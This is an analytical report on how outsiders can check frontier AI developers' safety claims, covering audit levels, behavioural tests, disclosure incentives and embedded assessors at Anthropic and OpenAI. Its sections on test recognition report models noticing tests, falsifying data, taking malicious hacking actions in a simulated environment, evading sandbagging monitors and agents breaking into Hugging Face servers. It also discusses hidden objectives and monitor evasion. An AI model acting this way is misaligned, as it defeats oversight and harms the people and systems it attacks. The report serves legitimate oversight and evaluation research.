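Nobody can refute a developer's claim that a risk is acceptable until the developer says what would make it unacceptable. Developers' written policies gave little help with this in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, though the scoring involved judgement and a young industry can be expected to fall short of aviation. No company reached 25 per cent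 for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe".

An overall judgement may also depend on an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it had assessed another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk (the risk from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties of this kind. A reader who doubts the assessment of Fable 5 will find little reassurance in the comparison.

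### How much outsiders may see

Outsiders can check more than the released product only if the developer lets them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to work:

- AL1 is black-box access. Assessors can question the model and read its answers and chain of thought, but cannot look inside it. They can also test versions without safety training and switch off the filters. The developer gives them basic information about the training data and makes statements about its own test results.
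- AL2 is grey-box access. Assessors can also retrain the model on their own examples and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They receive a detailed description of the developer's test methods.
- AL3 is white-box access. Assessors can examine and alter the model's internal calculations, and they receive full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

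AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 working days, and AL3 includes more.

With AL1, an assessor could in principle repeat OpenAI's honeypot test. To check the Codex figures, she would probably need the internal reports and transcripts that come with AL3. Even AL3 would not clearly cover the claim about Astra's chain of thought, because its list of documents does not include records of what the developer rewarded during training.

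Assessors have often had much less time than AL1 requires. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. Without time to design revealing tests or repeat faulty ones, assessors can miss a dangerous capability or exaggerate one. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but the code specifies only "appropriate" access, and they admit that other readings are possible.

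Even an assessor with plenty of access may have to rely on the company's word for some things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit should give its readers.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system, typically for a few weeks, relying heavily on company statements | Obvious dangerous capabilities and basic failures of safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
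| AAL-2, moderate | Work for months, repeat some internal tests and interview staff | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, including the computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

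In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best anyone had done so far. They recommended it as a minimum for the most advanced AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They guessed that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

A system card without an outside audit gives less assurance than any of these levels. Readers can also apply an audit's findings too broadly. For example, an AAL-1 audit may correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled, while employees use an internal version that has wider permissions and that the auditors never saw.

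The table contains predictions by experts, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI companies. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit catches a cherry-picked result. Researchers could measure this by planting false claims in a consenting company's records and counting how many the auditors find, much as a LIGO team tested colleagues with an artificial signal.

### Can behavioural tests show that a danger is absent?

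Popper's asymmetry applies to AI models too. If a model breaks into a secure computer once, it can do so, but no number of failed attempts proves that it cannot. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that behavioural tests can measure bias or show that a capability is present, but deny that such tests can verify the absence of hidden objectives or deception. If one model has a hidden objective that it conceals whenever someone is testing it, and another has no hidden objective, both produce the same test results, so nobody can tell from the results which model is which.

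They also argue that governments are asking for exactly this kind of verification. They examined 21 laws, bills, guidelines and voluntary policies, and recorded four things about each:

1. what it explicitly asks developers to do or produce
2. what would have to be true of a model for the request to make sense
3. what evidence it accepts
4. how much access to the model that evidence assumes

Seth and Sankarapu then rated each one green if independent assessors could routinely check the relevant claims, amber if they could do so partly or under special arrangements, and red if they would need access they generally lack. Sixteen were amber and three were red. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, was part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution received no rating. Changing the five most debatable amber ratings did not affect the pair's main conclusion, because assessors still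 could not check claims about hidden dangers.

This survey is weaker than the argument about the two models. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of their 21 ratings against the original legal texts, and they refer to four red ratings although their table has three. One of the red ratings is for SB 53, a 2025 California law whose text they did consult. They write that it has no civil penalties, but Stelling and colleagues cite a section that allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety policy.

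The rating for SB 53 also depends heavily on interpretation. By Seth and Sankarapu's own account, the law explicitly requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They infer that these requirements make sense only if developers can establish the absence of certain dangers. A critic could reply that legislators wanted a careful assessment of the risks, not proof that there were none.

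Behavioural tests can be good evidence even about hidden objectives. They cannot give certainty, as the two models show, but neither can tests in physics, as Duhem had already shown. The example also depends on a model that conceals its objective perfectly. A model that conceals its objective only most of the time will fail some tests, so each pass makes a hidden objective less likely. An objective that never affected a model's behaviour would not hurt anyone. The worry is that a model will behave worse in use than in tests, and developers can reduce this risk by making tests resemble ordinary use and by monitoring the model after release.

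Supporters of behavioural tests can also point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without demanding certainty. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody yet has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. This is a reason to put less trust in an AI system's passing result, but the result still has some value.

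Seth and Sankarapu also want assessors to look inside models. One tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This was a proper blind test because the organisers knew the answer. However, the fourth team lacked both the internals and the data, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

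Researchers develop probes on known examples of deception, and deception that arises by itself may look different inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu call a version of this worry the strongest objection to their proposal, and suggest relying on three different internal methods only when all three agree. One result that would change their minds is if ordinary tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release over two or three years. To judge whether this had happened, someone would need to know how many hidden objectives the tests had missed, which is possible if researchers plant them, as Marks did.

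### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently in a test just because it notices that the task looks artificial. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. OpenAI reports in the card that Apollo still did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

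An outsider also learns less from repeating a test if the model can recognise it. If she repeats OpenAI's test exactly, she can find out whether the company reported the result correctly or set up the test wrongly. But the model gets the same clues as before, so if it behaved well because it recognised the test, it will probably do so again. She would learn more from a new test that looks more like ordinary work.

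In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated its comparison using only the tasks in which it saw no sign that either model recognised the test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, but the check can exclude only recognition that a model puts into words, and Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, Astra could evade the monitors designed to detect this. These experiments don't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to.

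A model's recognition that it is being tested can also make bad results less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes identified the clues correctly. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the results would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute warned that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

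### Discounting a favourable result

Readers can put a rough figure on how far to trust a developer that tests its own model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a model lacks some dangerous capability. A model without the capability passes the developer's test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it passes 20 per cent of the time. If the developer runs the test once and would have reported either result, a pass raises the probability that the capability is absent to

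$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

Now suppose the developer can run three independent versions of the test and report only the best result, like the owner who hires several inspectors and publishes one favourable report. A model without the capability will almost certainly pass at least one. A model with it will do so with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. The reported pass now raises the probability only to

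$$\frac{0.7 \times (1-0.05^3)}{0.7 \times (1-0.05^3) + 0.3 \times (1-0.8^3)} \approx 0.83$$

If the reader had learned instead that the model passed one version and failed the other two, the probability would have fallen to about 0.04. With ten versions to choose from, a reported pass would raise the probability only from 0.7 to 0.72.

The reader usually does not know how many versions the developer ran. If he thinks one version and three versions are equally likely, his estimate should be about 0.87. The calculation also assumes that the versions are independent. If the three tests are nearly identical, the developer gains little by choosing among them.

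The same calculation can include test recognition. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability has an even chance of recognising the test and hiding what it can do. It would pass 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, and one honestly reported pass would raise the probability that the capability is absent to 0.79. If an outsider repeated the test and the model passed again, the probability would rise only to 0.80, because a model that recognised the test once would recognise it again. Without recognition, a second independent pass would have raised the probability from 0.92 to 0.98.

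These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows exactly how often a dangerous model would pass a given test, but they can help readers decide what to look for in a safety report. A test is more convincing if it has caught another model, as the honeypot caught Sol, or if the developer could not have trained the model to pass it. OpenAI says it finished training Astra before it created a test of whether a model accepts another program's refusal to let it act, but outsiders cannot verify the timing.

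Unfavourable results usually deserve more trust than favourable ones, because a company has less reason to invent them. OpenAI disclosed that the Codex monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and that Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. Its announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level is more ambiguous, because it obliged the company to add safeguards but also advertised a powerful product.

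### What silence reveals

A developer can also leave a result out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that withholding information does not help a seller who knows the quality of his goods, can prove it at no cost and cannot lie, provided that buyers know he has the evidence. In equilibrium, buyers take silence to mean the worst possible quality, so every seller reveals what he knows, except perhaps the one with the worst goods, who gains nothing either way.

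Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer wants readers to think its score is as high as possible. If readers assumed that a silent developer scored 50, the average, every developer with a higher score would publish. The silent ones would then all be below 50, so readers would assume they scored 25. Every developer above 25 would then publish, and this would continue until every developer with a score above 0 had published.

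Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing a score does as much harm to a developer as losing 10 points. If everyone below some score *t* stays silent, readers will assume that a silent developer has *t*/2. A developer with exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing when

$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2}$$

so *t* is 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and readers cannot tell a score of 2 from a score of 19. AI developers do face such costs. As Charnock and colleagues point out, details of safeguards could help attackers, and details of training could help competitors. These are genuine reasons for secrecy, but they also give developers with bad results a respectable excuse.

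A different problem, which Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that readers may not know whether a silent developer has any evidence. Suppose that half of all developers have never run the test, and that disclosure is free again. A silent developer may have a bad score or no score, so readers should not assume the worst. Their estimate for a silent developer should be about 41, and every developer that scored below that will stay silent. A developer that scored 30, for example, benefits because readers can't tell it from one that never ran the test.

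The theorem also assumes that a developer can prove whatever it discloses. OpenAI's HealthBench score nearly meets this assumption because outsiders can repeat the test, but its count of 34 flags does not, since a dishonest company with 300 flags could also report 34.

Developers could reduce Dye's problem by listing the tests they plan to run before they know the results, so that readers would notice if a report left one out. A developer can also state whether it has results that conflict with an assessor's. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. If that statement were false, it would be a lie rather than an omission, and a lie is riskier for a company if a former employee later talks. An assessor embedded in the company could look for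 missing results herself.

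## On what terms outside assessors enter AI companies

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an online connection in June 2026. METR (2026) said at the top of its report that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers could not know whether the approval process had changed what METR wrote.

Three months later, the heads of two companies promised much better access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a developer's systems for a period. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like access". An embedded assessor can, for instance, question the person who ran a test. How much readers gain from such an assessment depends on the terms the assessor has to accept, which varied a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

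### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already let outsiders into its offices that summer to investigate a security incident. In July, autonomous agents powered by its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

The work was first planned for two days. Reuters reported that it took six days over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have reported on a partial record.

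Even six days was far too little time for them to read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they called significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

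Evidence can therefore stay closed to someone who has all the files, because there are too many to read. Investigators can at least check their AI readers by rereading a random sample themselves, as the auditors of the Six Cities study did with Harvard's records. If an AI reader misjudges one transcript in twenty, rereading 60 will almost certainly turn up at least one error. But the investigators would still not know which of the remaining transcripts it had misjudged.

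OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The investigators said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted worrying that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and said this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers can now allow for it.

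### Bargaining over publication

Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One person said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only for assessors it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

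The companies feared that assessors would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic also cited the risk that malicious people could misuse some details of its safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These fears are reasonable, but a trade secret may also be the best evidence about a risk. For example, an assessor trying to show whether OpenAI had put pressure on Astra's chain of thought would probably have to cite training records that the company would rather keep from its competitors.

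Two of the safeguards under discussion had drawbacks. Having company employees observe the embedded teams at work might protect secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to tell an assessor about a botched test while a colleague is watching. Barring assessors from working inside two companies at once would also stop anyone from comparing the two first-hand. Anthropic settled on a milder restriction with METR, under which a small team sees Anthropic's material and the rest of METR's staff, who have other projects, do not.

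The assessors made demands too. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they tell readers about any redactions or limits on access.

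### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced a system with three tiers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of what they write. METR, the only assessor in the top tier, has similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

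Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The lack of architectural details could matter, because a model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning it writes down where a monitor can read it.

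Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to redact information, but only in narrow categories that Anthropic had to define in advance, so it cannot add a category after reading an unwelcome finding. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. In November, METR published a finding about Anthropic with the supporting evidence redacted.

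According to Infobae, Anthropic also named four things an outside assessor needs: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not have that freedom to publish, so its favourable reviews should count for less than METR's. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

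### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo and Transluce published their terms in some detail, so readers can compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
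| What they may see | Internal tools on a par with the company's risk assessors | Models and records that bear on four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Whom they may question | Employees generally | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI approves |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Whatever is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Any access beyond the agreed terms |
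| What it may redact | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What they may say about refusals | Whether redactions were justified | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

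Apollo's four claims are about subversion, which here means a model secretly working against its developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from OpenAI's announcement: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is falsifiable. For example, a transcript of a model sabotaging its own monitor during ordinary work at OpenAI would refute the third. But the agreement covers only certain models and periods, so Apollo might never see that transcript.

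Apollo also has to follow an unusual rule about what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a test did not work properly, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is sensible because one engineer may be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers cannot tell whether the statement was false or true but embarrassing.

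Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a different restriction. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour, and it will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such a model. A company may use a model internally that it considers too dangerous to release, and OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons only weeks earlier. The contract requires Transluce to stay silent about an unreleased model whether or not it finds something alarming, so readers cannot learn even the little they usually could from silence.

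The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. This helps guard against executives withholding bad news. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. The public still has to trust the committee, whose members sit on the board of the foundation that controls the company.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could use the same power to exclude a strong critic. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

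METR has much less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's advice may well make OpenAI's models safer, and the company says it will publish some findings, but outsiders should not treat it as an inspector reporting to the public.

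Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare their conditions without searching several announcements. Readers will have to wait for the results, since Transluce's six weeks start in early December and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo had not given a starting date.

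### Less than an employee sees

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI employees' Slack messages and that only two seemed able to interview staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

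OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Some of the critics had reasons to be hostile. Mother Jones, which called the assessments not truly independent, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But Transluce, which had just signed an agreement with OpenAI and hoped for a larger one, also said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The critics were right, at least, that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised in September.

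The agreements can still be useful. Apollo can examine training records that ChatGPT users cannot see, and unlike METR in June, it does not need OpenAI's approval for its whole text. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI fell short of the promise, but he was glad that the company was admitting credible assessors without being forced to.

### The October dismissals

Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

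OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, said it had never dismissed anyone for that, and repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

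The researchers gave a different account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which Korbak said a manager had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking anything. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

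Outsiders cannot settle whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation, and the researchers say they do not know exactly what they are accused of. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* observed that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. Hardly any of them can have seen the evidence, so their agreement adds little support to the researchers' account. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the recipients of the researchers' letter, could examine the file and report whether the evidence supports the dismissals, which would at least give the public a second opinion.

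Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made employees more careful about what they tell assessors. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over his dealings with METR does not know what she is allowed to say, so it is safest for her to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling employees in writing what they may share. Its list of approved contacts does this for the people on it, but may discourage everyone else from talking to assessors. Von Arx thought conversations with employees were important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed.

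### Do embedded assessors remain outsiders?

An assessor embedded in an AI company is no longer an outsider once she has access to its systems. Her readers still lack that access, so they need to know whether she would tell them if she found something bad.

METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, but it needs their cooperation. Its website lists fifteen risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. METR did the other three without a company's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek or Qwen, two Chinese developers that let people download their models. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could not do most of this work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

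Dependence of this kind weakens favourable reports much more than unfavourable ones. Suppose that the earlier inspector, who approved 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, now turns half of her unfavourable verdicts into approvals for fear of losing access. She will approve 95 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, so the weight of an approval falls from 4.5 to

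$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 1.6$$

She still rejects 5 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. A rejection from her is therefore eight times as likely if the claim is false, the same ratio as when she had nothing to fear. An outsider should discount a dependent assessor's praise but give her criticism full weight. The halving is an invented figure, and fear may have the subtler effect of softening a report's wording, as METR and Redwood's remarks about the Hugging Face investigation suggest.

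METR has sharply criticised Anthropic, a company it works with. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case about AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found significant problems with the argument's rigour, including its reliance on a small survey of how people used the model. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other assessor. This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic will tolerate it, though a company may react differently to a finding that threatens the release of a profitable model.

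There may also be too few assessors. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He sells security services and had not seen the arrangement from inside, but what happened at OpenAI in August supports him. METR's six can choose which parts of Anthropic to examine. Their findings about those parts may be sound, but their silence about the rest does not imply approval.

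### Access by law

Anthropic and OpenAI let these assessors in voluntarily, and either company can decline to invite them back. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page accord does not say how evaluators should work. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, but this claim would be hard to disprove because the text gives so few details.

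The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does not choose the experts, who do not need its goodwill to be allowed back.

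American states have also turned to legislation on auditing AI companies, including SB 315 in Illinois and bills in California in 2026. Even when the law requires an audit, the auditor lacks the Commission's independence if the company can choose her and negotiate what she sees. She then has much the same reason to be tactful as METR had in August.

Courts can also obtain closed evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In an American civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, but it could not limit the state's lawyers to a list of approved employees. This kind of access usually comes after something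 has gone wrong.

Legal power to inspect does not guarantee that the public will learn what the inspectors find. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, those examiners can enter without the bank's consent and order it to fix problems. But American law generally keeps bank examiners' findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Its depositors could read about them seven weeks later, when the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure.

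## An outside finding with its evidence redacted: METR on Anthropic

METR published its conclusion about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, only a week after its investigators had finished. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, mostly because it used AI in its research. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can't easily work out the pace themselves, because most of the research happens inside a few companies.

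### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their time at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year in all. They interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

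The project began before Anthropic gave METR embedded access in October, and its terms were worse for readers because Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, which includes the benchmark scores of unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on records and on what people told it.

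Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data for METR, analysing it and commenting on the work. METR thought these researchers knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help made the assessment better informed, but METR could easily have inherited any mistakes they made in collecting the data. A random check against the original records, like the one in the Six Cities study, would reduce this risk.

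Midway through the inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion about this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But a company that can narrow an inspection partway through can keep unwanted findings out of the report without redacting them.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

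### Twice as fast as what?

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. If Anthropic's models gained *b* points a year before October 2025 and have gained *b*′ points a year since, the acceleration is

$$r = \frac{b'}{b}$$

METR's main estimate of *r* is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer version of the estimate, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

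The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. According to Brinsa, it allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The benchmark scores alone do not establish a doubling, because the range includes 1.1, which would be a negligible acceleration.

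The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

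METR's overall judgement also rests on other evidence, much of it redacted. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3, and the team still had significant disagreements.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller figure. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German, it explains that research tends to bring diminishing returns and that progress depends on increasing computing power. A clear acceleration would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in something else. Investigators who report something they did not expect to find deserve a little more trust, but METR's investigators had just spent eleven weeks working with people who felt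 that AI was making them much faster.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

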